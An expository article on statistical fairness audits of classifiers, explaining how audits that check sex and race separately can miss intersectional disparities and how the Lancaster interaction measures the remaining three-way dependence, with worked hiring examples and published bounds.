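# Fairness audits that test one protected attribute at a time, and the three-way dependence they can miss

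## Fairness audits and the kinds of statistical independence

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes, such as job applicants to interview and job applicants to reject. A fairness audit checks whether those decisions fall differently on different groups, usually groups that law or policy protects. In the simplest kind of audit, the auditor takes one characteristic at a time, comparing men with women, then Black people with white people, and passes the classifier if the rates in each comparison are close. A classifier can pass both comparisons and still reject every Black woman who applies, because variables can be independent two at a time without being independent all together.

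### What an auditor collects and reports

A fairness audit starts with a table that has one row per person. Each row holds the person's protected attributes (characteristics such as sex or race, on which the law restricts unequal treatment), the classifier's prediction, written Ŷ, and sometimes the true outcome it was trying to predict. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) give the auditor only this table. The auditor need not see the classifier's other inputs, such as a credit scorer's proprietary consumer data, or even know that they exist. The auditor then sorts the people into groups and compares a summary statistic across the groups. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, treat this as the field's standard procedure.

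True outcomes let the auditor compare errors as well as decisions. Equalised odds, for example, requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. But true outcomes are hard to get. Buyl and De Bie give the example of predictive policing, where the data record arrests, not crimes, and police make more arrests among the people they watch more closely. Selection rates avoid this problem because they need only attributes and decisions. That makes them practical for a system already in use, as *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out, though equal rates are not evidence that the system judges qualifications correctly. An error-rate audit is a selection-rate audit run only on people who share a true outcome, so the same group arithmetic applies to both.

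The result also depends on which decision goes into the table. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found five disparities by following candidates through the separate stages of the process. An audit of overall selection rates by gender, from registration to hiring, would have passed the same system.

The selection rate of a group is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, so the most selected group always has a ratio of 1.00. Both definitions appear in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), in which New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set out how to audit automated hiring tools. The department worked through a hypothetical résumé screener. These are some of its figures, with the sexes compared with each other,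 the races with each other, and the combinations with other combinations:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 43.9% | 0.85 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
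| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The customary American threshold for the ratio is 0.80. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), publishes it as the four-fifths rule in guidelines from 1978. Federal enforcers generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

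The last row of the table shows why the hedge is there. In the department's example, every sex and every race has a ratio of at least 0.80, but Native American women fall below it. There are only 17 of them, though, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. New York's rule lets the auditor exclude from the ratio calculations any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In this example, the exemption covers one racial category and three intersectional groups (people who share a combination of attribute values), including Native American women.

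The rule's federal standing is now in doubt. The government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations in July 2026, after the Justice Department issued an opinion that they were unlawful. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. The rule is still used as a calculation, and *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) lists it, next to New York's impact ratios, among the measures that guide established audits.

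### Statistical parity as independence

Statistical parity holds when every group has the same selection rate. For a protected attribute A, and with the vertical bar read as "given that", the condition is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1) for every value a.

This is also the condition for Ŷ and A to be independent. Two variables are independent when knowing the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other or, equivalently, when the probability of any two values occurring together is the product of their separate probabilities. Because Ŷ has only two values here, groups with equal acceptance rates also have equal refusal rates, so comparing acceptance rates is enough to check independence.

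Auditors measure departures from parity as a difference or a ratio between groups' selection rates. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses both, a statistical parity difference (zero at parity) and a disparate impact ratio (one at parity). Both measures indicate parity when the rates are equal, but the same departure can look large on one and small on the other. Selection rates of 2% and 1% differ by one percentage point and have a ratio of 0.50. Rates of 99% and 98% also differ by one point, but their ratio is 0.99. If the auditor of the second system counts refusals instead of acceptances, the rates become 1% and 2%, and the ratio is 0.50.

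Independence is a stronger condition when the classifier produces a score. For scoring tools, New York's rule requires the auditor to compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Two groups can match on that share even if one of them has all the highest scores, and an employer who interviews only the top tenth would meet only members of that group.

### Independent in pairs, dependent together

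An audit with two protected attributes, A1 and A2, involves three variables, and "independent" now has two meanings. The variables are pairwise independent if every two of them are independent of each other. They are jointly independent if the distribution of all three is the product of their separate distributions:

P(A1 = a, A2 = b, Ŷ = y) = P(A1 = a) · P(A2 = b) · P(Ŷ = y) for every a, b and y.

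Joint independence implies pairwise independence, since summing its product rule over all values of one variable leaves the product rule for the other two. The converse is false, and the standard counterexample, which textbooks credit to the mathematician Sergei Bernstein, uses two coins.

Toss two fair coins and write X and Y for the results, with +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The third variable is the product XY, which is +1 when the coins match and −1 when they differ. Sejdinovic, Gretton and Bergsma (2013), in *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions*, open with this triple. It has four possible outcomes, each with probability 1/4:

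| X | Y | XY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

In any two columns, each of the four possible pairs of values appears in exactly one row, so its probability is 1/4, which is 1/2 times 1/2. The three variables are therefore pairwise independent, and knowing only the first coin gives no information about whether the coins match. Under joint independence, though, each of the eight combinations of three values would have probability 1/8. Here four of them have probability 1/4 and the other four never occur, because any two of the variables determine the third.

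To turn the coins into an audit, let X be +1 for a man and −1 for a woman, let Y be +1 for a Black applicant and −1 for a white one, and let the classifier accept an applicant whenever XY is +1. It then accepts exactly the Black men and the white women. This is the example with which Kearns and colleagues introduce what they call fairness gerrymandering, in a population where sex and race are independent and each divides the people evenly. The selection rates are:

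| | Black | White | Both races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who tests one attribute at a time sees only the margins of this table. Men, women, Black applicants and white applicants all have a selection rate of 50% and an impact ratio of 1.00, the best possible result. Inside the table, however, Black women and white men have a selection rate of zero. More data would not help, because the margins are equal in the population, not just in the sample. Knowing the true outcomes would not help either. When Kearns and colleagues add a true label, set by another independent coin flip for each person, the error rates follow the same pattern as the selection rates. They are equal on each attribute and as unequal as possible across the combinations.

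Nobody would deploy this classifier, but the same pattern can occur with rates less extreme than 0% and 100%. Buyl and De Bie illustrate a milder version in which men, women, lighter-skinned people and darker-skinned people each receive positive decisions half the time, but lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women receive them less often than darker-skinned men and lighter-skinned women. Darker-skinned women, the smallest group in the example, have the lowest rate.

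An audit of one attribute at a time can still detect some effects that depend on a combination of attributes. Sejdinovic and colleagues illustrate three-way dependence with coffee, which is sweet only if it is both sugared and stirred. The illustration is loose, because sweetness still depends on sugar when stirring is ignored. If people stir half of all cups, half of the sugared cups are sweet and none of the unsugared ones are. Similarly, a classifier that refused all Black women and accepted everyone else would fail an ordinary audit in the evenly divided population, because it would select 50% of women and 100% of men. The selection rates for each attribute stay equal only if gains elsewhere offset one group's losses, as the white women's acceptances do in the example of Kearns and colleagues.

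### Three hypotheses that are easy to confuse

An auditor with two attributes might be testing any of three claims:

- **Parity on each attribute.** Ŷ is independent of A1, and Ŷ is independent of A2. Men and women have equal selection rates, and so do Black and white people.
- **Intersectional parity.** Ŷ is independent of the pair (A1, A2). All four intersectional groups have the same selection rate.
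- **Joint independence.** Ŷ, A1 and A2 are all independent of one another in the sense of the product formula.

Intersectional parity implies parity on each attribute. The selection rate of men is a weighted average of the rates of Black men and white men, and the same holds for the other groups, so if every subgroup has the same rate, each larger group has that rate too. The converse is false because different subgroup rates can have the same average. For example, if the four subgroups are equal in size, and all Black men and white women are selected but no white men or Black women are, then the selection rate is 50% for men, women, Black people and white people.

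Joint independence requires intersectional parity and also requires A1 and A2 to be independent of each other. The

 second condition depends only on who applied, not on the classifier. In the New York department's hypothetical pool, women make up 48% of the white applicants, 42% of the Black applicants and 27% of the Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander applicants, so sex and race are dependent before anyone has made a decision. If the employer drew half of the applicants by lot instead of using the screener, every intersectional group would have the same chance of selection, but joint independence would still fail, and the employer could achieve it only by changing who applies.

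An auditor of selection rates should therefore test for intersectional parity. Parity on each attribute is too weak a condition, since the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women satisfies it. A fair lottery can violate joint independence, so that condition is too strong. Statistical software nonetheless offers tests of joint independence, often called total or mutual independence, and they look like the natural choice for three variables. Sejdinovic and colleagues warn that the quantity their own total-independence test is based on is not zero when two of the variables depend on each other and the third is independent of the pair. With enough applicants, an auditor who ran such a test on the lottery would get a significant result and might blame the selection procedure for the make-up of the applicant pool.

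Correlation between the attributes does affect how to read the single-attribute rates. If a screener accepted all the white applicants in that same pool and nobody else, it would select 30% of the men and 33% of the women. An auditor who looked only at sex would find a small disparity, with an impact ratio of 0.91, but could not tell that it came entirely from race.

Testing intersectional parity requires no new theory. Sejdinovic and colleagues note that one can treat a pair of variables as a single variable. Two yes/no attributes then become one attribute with four values, which the auditor checks against Ŷ in the usual way. But if the check fails, the auditor still can't tell whether the classifier disfavours women of every race or only some combinations of sex and race. To distinguish these cases, the auditor needs a measure such as the Lancaster interaction, which is the part of a three-variable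 distribution that remains after subtracting everything its pairs explain.

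## The Lancaster interaction and when it is zero

The measure is named after H. O. Lancaster, a statistician at the University of Sydney who worked on tables that sort people by three or more characteristics. His paper *On tests of independence in several dimensions*, submitted in 1959, divided the total dependence among three variables into one part for each pair and another for all three together. He gave the general definition in his 1969 book, *The Chi-Squared Distribution*.

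Bernd Streitberg revised that definition in *Lancaster interactions revisited* (1990) because, with four or more variables, the original can be non-zero even when the variables fall into two groups that are independent of each other. The two definitions agree for three variables, so an audit with two protected attributes can use either.

Most statisticians who analyse such tables use log-linear models instead, which define interaction through ratios of probabilities. Ip, Wang and Yeh (2004) point out in *Structural decompositions of multivariate distributions with applications in moment and cumulant* that a drawback of these models is that the part describing two variables can change when the analyst adds a third variable to the table. In Lancaster's division, the part for two variables stays the same. This property is useful for an audit because a single-attribute audit uses a table that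 omits the other attribute, and the disparity it measures carries over unchanged into the three-variable analysis.

### What the formula subtracts

Write X, Y and Z for the three variables. In an audit, X is the first protected attribute (A1, here sex), Y is the second (A2, here race), and Z is the prediction Ŷ. P_XYZ is the joint distribution of all three, P_XY is the joint distribution of X and Y, and P_X is the distribution of X alone. The Lancaster interaction is

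Δ_L = P_XYZ − P_XY P_Z − P_XZ P_Y − P_YZ P_X + 2 P_X P_Y P_Z.

It has one value for every combination of sex, race and decision, and the value can be positive or negative. For selected Black women, the terms are as follows:

- P_XYZ is the share of the population who are selected Black women.
- P_XY P_Z is the share of Black women times the overall selection rate. The first term would equal this if the decision were independent of sex and race taken together.
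- P_XZ P_Y is the share of selected women times the share of Black people. It allows for a difference between the selection rates of men and women, but treats race as unrelated to both sex and the decision.
- P_YZ P_X is the share of selected Black people times the share of women, which allows for a difference between the races and treats sex as unrelated to the rest.
- P_X P_Y P_Z is what the share would be under joint independence.

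The coefficient 2 corrects for overcounting. Each of the three subtracted products includes the joint-independence share as its starting point, so subtracting all three removes that share three times, and the last term puts it back twice. Rearranging the formula makes this clearer:

P_XYZ = P_X P_Y P_Z + (P_XY − P_X P_Y) P_Z + (P_XZ − P_X P_Z) P_Y + (P_YZ − P_Y P_Z) P_X + Δ_L.

The right-hand side starts from joint independence and adds the dependence of each pair. Δ_L is whatever is still missing.

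Streitberg (1999), in *Exploring interactions in high-dimensional tables*, shows that no other coefficients would work. He looks for a weighted sum of the five products in which P_XYZ has weight 1 and which is zero whenever the distribution factorises, meaning that at least one variable is independent of the other two together. Suppose Z is independent of the pair (X, Y). Then P_XYZ equals P_XY P_Z, and the other three products all equal P_X P_Y P_Z. For the sum to be zero however strongly X and Y depend on each other, P_XY P_Z must have weight −1 to cancel P_XYZ. The same argument with X or Y as the independent variable gives the other two pairwise products weight −1. If all three variables are independent, all five products are equal, so the weights must add up to zero and P_X P_Y P_Z must have weight 2.

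These steps also show that Δ_L is zero if any one variable is independent of the other two together. If Z is that variable, the first two terms of the formula cancel, and the remaining terms are multiples of P_X P_Y P_Z whose coefficients sum to −1 − 1 + 2 = 0. The other two cases follow by swapping the variables.

If the audited decisions satisfy intersectional parity, the Lancaster interaction Δ_L is zero, even if sex and race are correlated among the applicants, as they are in the fair lottery. A non-zero Δ_L therefore rules out intersectional parity.

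### Pairwise independence does not make it zero

The Lancaster interaction is zero when one variable is independent of the other two *together*. A common mistake is to read this as "independent of each of the other two" and conclude that the interaction is zero whenever the variables are pairwise independent. If that were true, the measure would miss the dependence in the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, where sex, race and decision are pairwise independent.

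Under pairwise independence P_XY equals P_X P_Y, and likewise for the other pairs, so each of the three subtracted products equals P_X P_Y P_Z. Three copies come off and two go back on, leaving

Δ_L = P_XYZ − P_X P_Y P_Z.

When every pair of the three variables is independent, the Lancaster interaction Δ_L is the actual joint probability minus the probability under joint independence, so it is zero for every outcome only if the three variables are jointly independent. For two fair coins and a variable that records whether they match, Δ_L is 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8 for each of the four outcomes that occur and 0 − 1/8 = −1/8 for each of the four that do not.

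Lancaster's paper already stated this correctly. He sorted three-variable distributions into eight types, according to whether the three-way part is zero and how many of the pairwise parts are. In one type, only the three-way part is nonzero. He described its variables as independent in pairs, though none is independent of the other two jointly. *Dependence and dependence structures* (Böttcher, 2017) gives the correct general statement for distance multivariance, a closely related measure. Three variables are jointly independent if and only if they are pairwise independent *and* their multivariance is zero. These are two separate conditions, but the misstatement treats one as the cause of the other.

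### One number for three yes/no variables

Adding up Δ_L over all the values of any one variable always gives zero. Over the values of Z, for instance, P_XYZ adds up to P_XY and P_Z adds up to 1, so the total is

P_XY − P_XY − P_X P_Y − P_X P_Y + 2 P_X P_Y = 0.

If Z is a yes/no decision, this total has only two entries, so the value for selected Black women must be the negative of the value for refused Black women. Changing the sex or the race instead of the decision also reverses the sign. These changes connect all eight cells, so all eight values have the same size, and one number describes the whole measure.

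To find that number, code each variable as 0 or 1. Let p1 and p2 be the means of A1 and A2, which are the shares of people coded 1 on each attribute, and let q be the mean of Ŷ, which is the overall selection rate. Call the value in the cell where all three variables are 1 c. Then

c = P(A1 = 1, A2 = 1, Ŷ = 1) − q · P(A1 = 1, A2 = 1) − p2 · P(A1 = 1, Ŷ = 1) − p1 · P(A2 = 1, Ŷ = 1) + 2 · p1 · p2 · q.

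Multiplying out three brackets and averaging over the population gives the same expression, so

c = E[(A1 − p1)(A2 − p2)(Ŷ − q)],

where E stands for the average. Statisticians call this a third central moment. It extends the covariance, which is the average of a product of two such brackets and plays the same role for two yes/no variables. The value of Δ_L is c in cells with an even number of zeros and −c in cells with an odd number.

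Ip and colleagues work through an example with uneven probabilities. Three yes/no variables take the values 000 with probability 0.2, 001 with probability 0.3, 100 and 010 with probability 0.05 each, and the remaining four combinations with probability 0.1 each. In the cell 000 the formula gives

0.2 − (0.5)(0.4) − (0.25)(0.65) − (0.25)(0.65) + 2(0.65)(0.65)(0.4) = 0.013.

That cell has three zeros, so c = −0.013, and the other seven values follow without further calculation.

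For the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, code women as 1 on A1 and Black people as 1 on A2. The population is evenly divided and the classifier selects half of it, so all three means are 1/2:

| Group | Share of population | A1 − p1 | A2 − p2 | Ŷ − q | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black women | 1/4 | +1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 | −1/8 |
| White women | 1/4 | +1/2 | −1/2 | +1/2 | −1/8 |
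| Black men | 1/4 | −1/2 | +1/2 | +1/2 | −1/8 |
| White men | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/8 |

The average of the last column is c = −1/8. Under joint independence, selected Black women would make up one eighth of the population, but there are none. Coding men as 1 instead of women would make c = +1/8. The magnitude does not depend on the coding, and 1/8 is the largest magnitude Δ_L can have for three variables.

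The size of c depends on how common each attribute is. If few applicants are Black, c is close to zero no matter how the classifier treats them, because c measures a share of the whole population. Lancaster avoided this in his 1959 paper by dividing each bracket by its standard deviation, which turns c into a kind of three-way correlation. On that scale, c is −1 for the same classifier.

Three yes/no variables have eight joint probabilities that add up to 1, so seven of them can vary freely. The three means and three pairwise covariances fix six numbers, and c is the seventh. *Characterization of multi-way binary tables with uniform margins and fixed correlations* (2026) makes the general point that means and pairwise correlations do not determine the joint distribution of three or more yes/no variables. With three variables, the distributions that share the same means and correlations differ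 only in c. An auditor who knew the overall selection rate, the make-up of the applicant pool and the selection rates for each attribute would still need c to work out the rate for Black women.

When a variable has more than two values, one number is not enough to describe Δ_L. With two sexes, six racial categories and a yes/no decision, Δ_L has five free values, and it has more if the decision is replaced by a score. For the general case, Sejdinovic and colleagues cite Lancaster's criterion, which requires the third central moment to be zero for every choice of functions of the three variables (with finite variance), not only for the variables themselves. The difference matters for variables that jointly follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), because their third central moment is always zero. *On symmetric partition lattices and probability interactions* (Guella, 2026) proves that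 their Lancaster interaction, however, is zero only if the distribution factorises.

### Zero without parity

Intersectional parity makes Δ_L zero, but so do other arrangements, some of them plainly discriminatory. Suppose that, in the same evenly divided population with sex and race independent, a classifier accepts every white applicant and no Black applicant. Sex is then independent of race and decision together, so Δ_L is zero. Δ_L is zero whenever any one of the three variables is independent of the other two jointly, and that variable need not be the decision.

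It would still be something if a zero guaranteed that at least one variable was independent of the other two. Sejdinovic and colleagues show in an appendix that it does not. Their example gives probability 0.2 to each of the combinations 000 and 111 and probability 0.1 to each of the other six. To read it as an audit, code men, white applicants and selections as 1:

| Group | Refused | Selected | Selection rate |
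| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 0.1 | 0.2 | 67% |
| White women | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Black men | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Black women | 0.2 | 0.1 | 33% |

Each variable has a mean of 0.5, and any two of them are both 1 with probability 0.3. For selected white men, the formula therefore gives

0.2 − 3(0.3)(0.5) + 2(0.5)(0.5)(0.5) = 0.2 − 0.45 + 0.25 = 0,

and since one cell determines the others, Δ_L is zero everywhere. But no variable is independent of the other two, or even of one of them, because independence would make each pairwise probability 0.25 instead of 0.3.

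White men are twice as likely to be selected as Black women, even though c is zero. A single-attribute audit would find this problem. The selection rate is 60% for men and 40% for women, and also 60% for white applicants and 40% for Black applicants. The impact ratio is therefore 0.67 on both attributes, well below the four-fifths threshold. By contrast, the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women has an impact ratio of 1 on each attribute and the largest possible c.

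The Lancaster interaction is zero in this table because the formula subtracts the pairwise dependences, which account for the whole departure from joint independence. Sejdinovic and colleagues note that the conditional covariances are all equal. For example, the covariance of sex and race is 0.04 among both the people selected and the people refused.

Lancaster's eight types also include distributions like this one. He drew ten random samples of about 640 observations each from one in which every pair of variables had a correlation of 0.25 and the three-way part was zero. His chi-squared statistics for the pairwise dependence, which grow with the strength of the evidence, were above 29 in every sample. The statistic for the three-way part exceeded 3 in only one sample. An auditor with such data would usually find strong evidence of disparities on each attribute and little or no evidence of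 a Lancaster interaction.

The interaction can also be zero when disparities are more extreme. Guella gives a recipe for distributions of three or more variables that have zero interaction but do not factorise. With three variables, the recipe can produce a classifier that selects one intersectional group at a rate of 90%, two at 50% and the fourth at 10%, in a population where the two attributes are independent and evenly divided. Streitberg considers a table with only two non-empty cells, 000 and 111, each with probability 1/2. Audit data have this form if half the applicants are white men, half are Black women, and the classifier accepts every man and refuses every woman. Here c is 1/2 − 3(1/2)(1/2) + 2(1/8) = 0, although any one of the three variables determines the other two.

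Liu, Peach and Barahona (2025), in *Permutation-Free High-Order Interaction Tests*, write that Streitberg's version of the interaction is zero only if the distribution factorises in some way. This is false for three variables, where his version is the same as Lancaster's and the table with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 is a counterexample. Rubenstein, Chwialkowski and Gretton (2016), in *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions with Random Processes*, correctly state that when Δ_L is zero, one can draw no conclusion about whether any variable is independent of the other two. An auditor therefore cannot certify anything about a classifier from a zero Lancaster interaction alone, and must still check the selection rates on each attribute.

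## What equal rates on each attribute leave open

Neither equal selection rates on each attribute nor a zero Lancaster interaction is enough to establish intersectional parity, but the two together are. This is because the disparities that a single-attribute audit measures and the Lancaster interaction add up to the whole departure from intersectional parity. An auditor who has found equal rates for men and women, and for Black and white people, therefore has only the Lancaster interaction left to check.

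### Splitting a subgroup disparity

The departure from intersectional parity is P(A1, A2, Ŷ) − P(A1, A2) P(Ŷ), which is also how the formula for the Lancaster interaction begins:

Δ_L = P(A1, A2, Ŷ) − P(A1, A2) P(Ŷ) − P(A1, Ŷ) P(A2) − P(A2, Ŷ) P(A1) + 2 P(A1) P(A2) P(Ŷ).

Keep the first two terms where they are, move the rest to the other side, and pair one copy of the triple product with each of the two remaining terms. The result is

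P(A1, A2, Ŷ) − P(A1, A2) P(Ŷ) = Δ_L + P(A2) [P(A1, Ŷ) − P(A1) P(Ŷ)] + P(A1) [P(A2, Ŷ) − P(A2) P(Ŷ)].

The first bracket is zero when men and women have the same selection rate, and the second is zero when Black and white people do. A single-attribute audit checks these two conditions. If both brackets are zero, Δ_L is the entire remaining disparity. This is true even if sex and race are correlated among the applicants, because the derivation only rearranges terms and requires no assumption about how the attributes are related.

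The identity also applies to error rates. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025), which trains models to equalise these rates, reports results for each attribute separately and warns that equalising the rates on each attribute does not limit how much they can differ between subgroups.

Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, use a similar split to train fairer models. They penalise a model for the distance covariance between its predictions and all the protected attributes taken together. Distance covariance measures dependence and is zero only when two variables are independent. They prove that this penalty is the sum of one term per attribute and a joint term, but the joint term is not a Lancaster interaction. If sex and race are independent and evenly divided, and a classifier favours men and ignores race, Δ_L is zero but the joint term is about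 −0.29 times the term for sex. This does no harm in training, where only the total matters, but an auditor could not use the joint term to tell a three-way dependence from a disparity by sex alone.

### The same headcount in every group

For two yes/no attributes, Δ_L has the same size, |c|, in every cell. Suppose that both brackets are zero, and write q for the overall selection rate. Dividing the identity by a group's share of the population turns it into a statement about that group's selection rate:

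group's selection rate = q ± |c| / group's share.

When women and Black people are coded as 1, the rate is q + c/share for Black women and white men, and q − c/share for white women and Black men. A negative c therefore lowers the rates of Black women and white men and raises the other two.

Counting people gives the same result. If a fair lottery is changed so that Black women get 36 fewer selections, Black men must get 36 more to keep the rate for Black people unchanged. White men must then get 36 fewer to keep the rate for men unchanged, and white women must get 36 more to restore the totals for women and for white people. Every group gains or loses the same number of selections, so the rate changes most for the smallest group, which may be one of the groups that gain.

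### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 people apply, of whom 45% are white men, 35% white women, 8% Black men and 12% Black women, and that the classifier selects 30% of them. Sex and race are correlated in this pool, since women make up 60% of the Black applicants and 44% of the white ones. With c = −0.036, which is 36 people per thousand, the four rates are:

- White men: 0.30 − 0.036/0.45 = 22%
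- White women: 0.30 + 0.036/0.35 = 40.3%
- Black men: 0.30 + 0.036/0.08 = 75%
- Black women: 0.30 − 0.036/0.12 = 0%

| Group | Applicants | Selected at parity | Selected with c = −0.036 | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 450 | 135 | 99 | 22.0% | 0.29 |
| White women | 350 | 105 | 141 | 40.3% | 0.54 |
| Black men | 80 | 24 | 60 | 75.0% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 120 | 36 | 0 | 0% | 0.00 |

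A single-attribute audit of this classifier finds no disparity. The classifier selects 159 of 530 men, 141 of 470 women, 240 of 800 white people and 60 of 200 Black people. Each of these rates is 30%, so every single-attribute impact ratio is 1.00. The selected group is also 47% women and 20% Black, the same as the applicant pool, but it includes no Black women.

A milder version has c = −0.01, which moves 10 people per group instead of 36:

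| Group | Applicants | Selected with c = −0.01 | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 450 | 125 | 27.8% | 0.65 |
| White women | 350 | 115 | 32.9% | 0.77 |
| Black men | 80 | 34 | 42.5% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 120 | 26 | 21.7% | 0.51 |

The rates for each attribute are still exactly 30%, but three of the four intersectional groups fall below the four-fifths threshold, including white women, whose rate is above average. The ratios are this low partly because the comparison group, Black men, is the smallest and so has the rate furthest from 30%. Compared with white men, the largest group, Black women have a ratio of 0.78.

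There is a limit to how large c can be, because no selection rate can go below 0% or above 100%. A group that loses can lose at most q times its share, and a group that gains can gain at most (1 − q) times its share. The smallest of these four amounts is the limit. When c is negative in this example, Black women reach 0% first, at 0.30 × 0.12 = 0.036, so the first table shows the most extreme case. When c is positive, Black men reach 0% first, at 0.30 × 0.08 = 0.024. So c lies between −0.036 and +0.024, and the auditor can work out the range of rates that is compatible with perfect results on each attribute:

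| Group | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 22.0% | 35.3% |
| White women | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Black men | 0% | 75.0% |
| Black women | 0% | 50.0% |

An auditor thus learns a fair amount about the two large groups from a single-attribute audit and very little about the two small ones. The limit also makes c hard to interpret alone. If the classifier selected only 3% of applicants instead of 30%, c = −0.0036 would be enough to exclude every Black woman. An auditor who reports c should also report the group shares and the overall selection rate.

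### When single-attribute results bound the rest

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, ask when an auditor can infer intersectional disparities from single-attribute ones. To compare two groups, they divide one group's probability of receiving a given decision by the other's and take the absolute value of the logarithm. This is 0 when the probabilities are equal and log 3, or about 1.1, when one is three times the other. The largest value between groups defined by attribute k alone is that attribute's marginal unfairness, u_k*, and the largest value across all intersectional groups is the intersectional unfairness, u*. Both maxima cover refusals as well as acceptances.

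Their Proposition 3.1 has two conditions. The protected attributes must be independent of one another in the whole population, and they must also be independent of one another among people who received the same decision. If both hold, u* is at most the sum of the u_k*. The proof uses Bayes' rule, which gives

P(Ŷ = y | A1, A2) = P(A1, A2 | Ŷ = y) P(Ŷ = y) / P(A1, A2).

The second condition makes the numerator a product of one factor for each attribute, and the first does the same for the denominator. A group's rate is then the overall rate multiplied by one adjustment for sex and another for race. If neither attribute shows a disparity, both adjustments are 1, and every intersectional group has the overall rate.

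The pool of 1,000 applicants breaks both conditions. Sex and race are correlated among the applicants and dependent among the people selected. In the extreme version, 59% of the selected white people are women, and none of the selected Black people are. The second violation alone can hide a disparity. In a counterexample from Molina and Loiseau, the first condition holds because the two attributes are independent and evenly divided. Two of the groups have a rate of 75%, and the other two have 25%. Neither attribute shows a disparity on its own, but u* is log 3 because the attributes are dependent among people who received the same decision.

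When each attribute shows parity, the third-moment formula for c simplifies to

c = q × [covariance of A1 and A2 among those selected − covariance of A1 and A2 among all applicants].

In the extreme version of the example, the covariance of sex and race is 0.12 − 0.47 × 0.20 = 0.026 among the applicants and 0 − 0.47 × 0.20 = −0.094 among those selected. The difference is −0.12, and multiplying by 0.30 gives −0.036. Selection keeps the proportions of women and of Black people the same but changes how much the two groups overlap. Intersectional parity requires the overlap to stay the same too, whether or not the attributes are independent. A fair lottery in this pool breaks both of Molina and Loiseau's conditions and still treats every group equally, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

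For a yes/no decision, the conditions are also stricter than they look. The covariance of sex and race in the whole pool is the average of their covariances among the selected and the refused, plus a term proportional to

(difference in the share of women between selected and refused) × (difference in the share of Black people between selected and refused).

The conditions make all the covariances zero, so this product must be zero and at least one attribute must show exact parity. With two attributes and a yes/no decision, the proposition therefore applies only to classifiers with a disparity on at most one attribute. The sum has one non-zero term, and the worst intersectional ratio is the worst ratio on that attribute.

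Molina and Loiseau also give a version for auditors who care about only one of the decisions, such as selection. Its proof requires the protected attributes to be independent only among all applicants and among those selected, so there can still be disparities on both attributes. In this version u* equals the sum exactly, so the impact ratios multiply. A classifier with a ratio of 0.80 for sex and 0.80 for race would have a ratio of 0.64 for its worst-off intersectional group.

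Molina and Loiseau accept that real data will almost never meet the conditions by chance, so they also prove a bound that holds without them. It applies to most comparisons between people instead of all of them. Pick a decision at random, in proportion to how often the classifier makes it, then pick two people independently from those who received it, and compare their groups' probabilities of that decision. A classifier is (ε, δ)-probably intersectionally fair if the log ratio exceeds ε with probability at most δ. Theorem 3.2 states that every classifier satisfies this with

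ε = 2√2 · s* / √δ + (the largest sum of single-attribute log ratios for any one decision).

The quantity s* measures how far the data are from the two independence conditions, and is zero when both hold. It is based on the log of the ratio of each group's actual share to the share it would have if the attributes were independent. This log ratio has standard deviation σ in the whole population and σ_y within decisions, and s* = (σ^(2/3) + σ_y^(2/3))^(3/2). The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a variable can be far from its mean but is usually loose because it relies on so few assumptions.

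The bound is very loose in the mild version of the worked example. The single-attribute log ratios are all zero, and s* is about 0.42. With δ = 0.1, the bound is ε ≈ 3.76, so at most a tenth of comparisons have a ratio above 43 to 1. The largest actual ratio, between the selection rates of Black men and Black women, is 1.96 to 1.

Their experiments had similar results. They trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to predict poverty from about 2.5 million records of the 1990 US census, then audited it on 12 different sets of eight protected attributes, such as sex, being Hispanic and not speaking English at home. The bound was far above the true value. Adding up the single-attribute log ratios, as if the independence conditions held, gave a simpler estimate that was reasonably close to u* on average. With samples of 100 to 2,000 people, this sum also stabilized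 faster than a direct estimate that used a statistical prior to fill in sparse groups.

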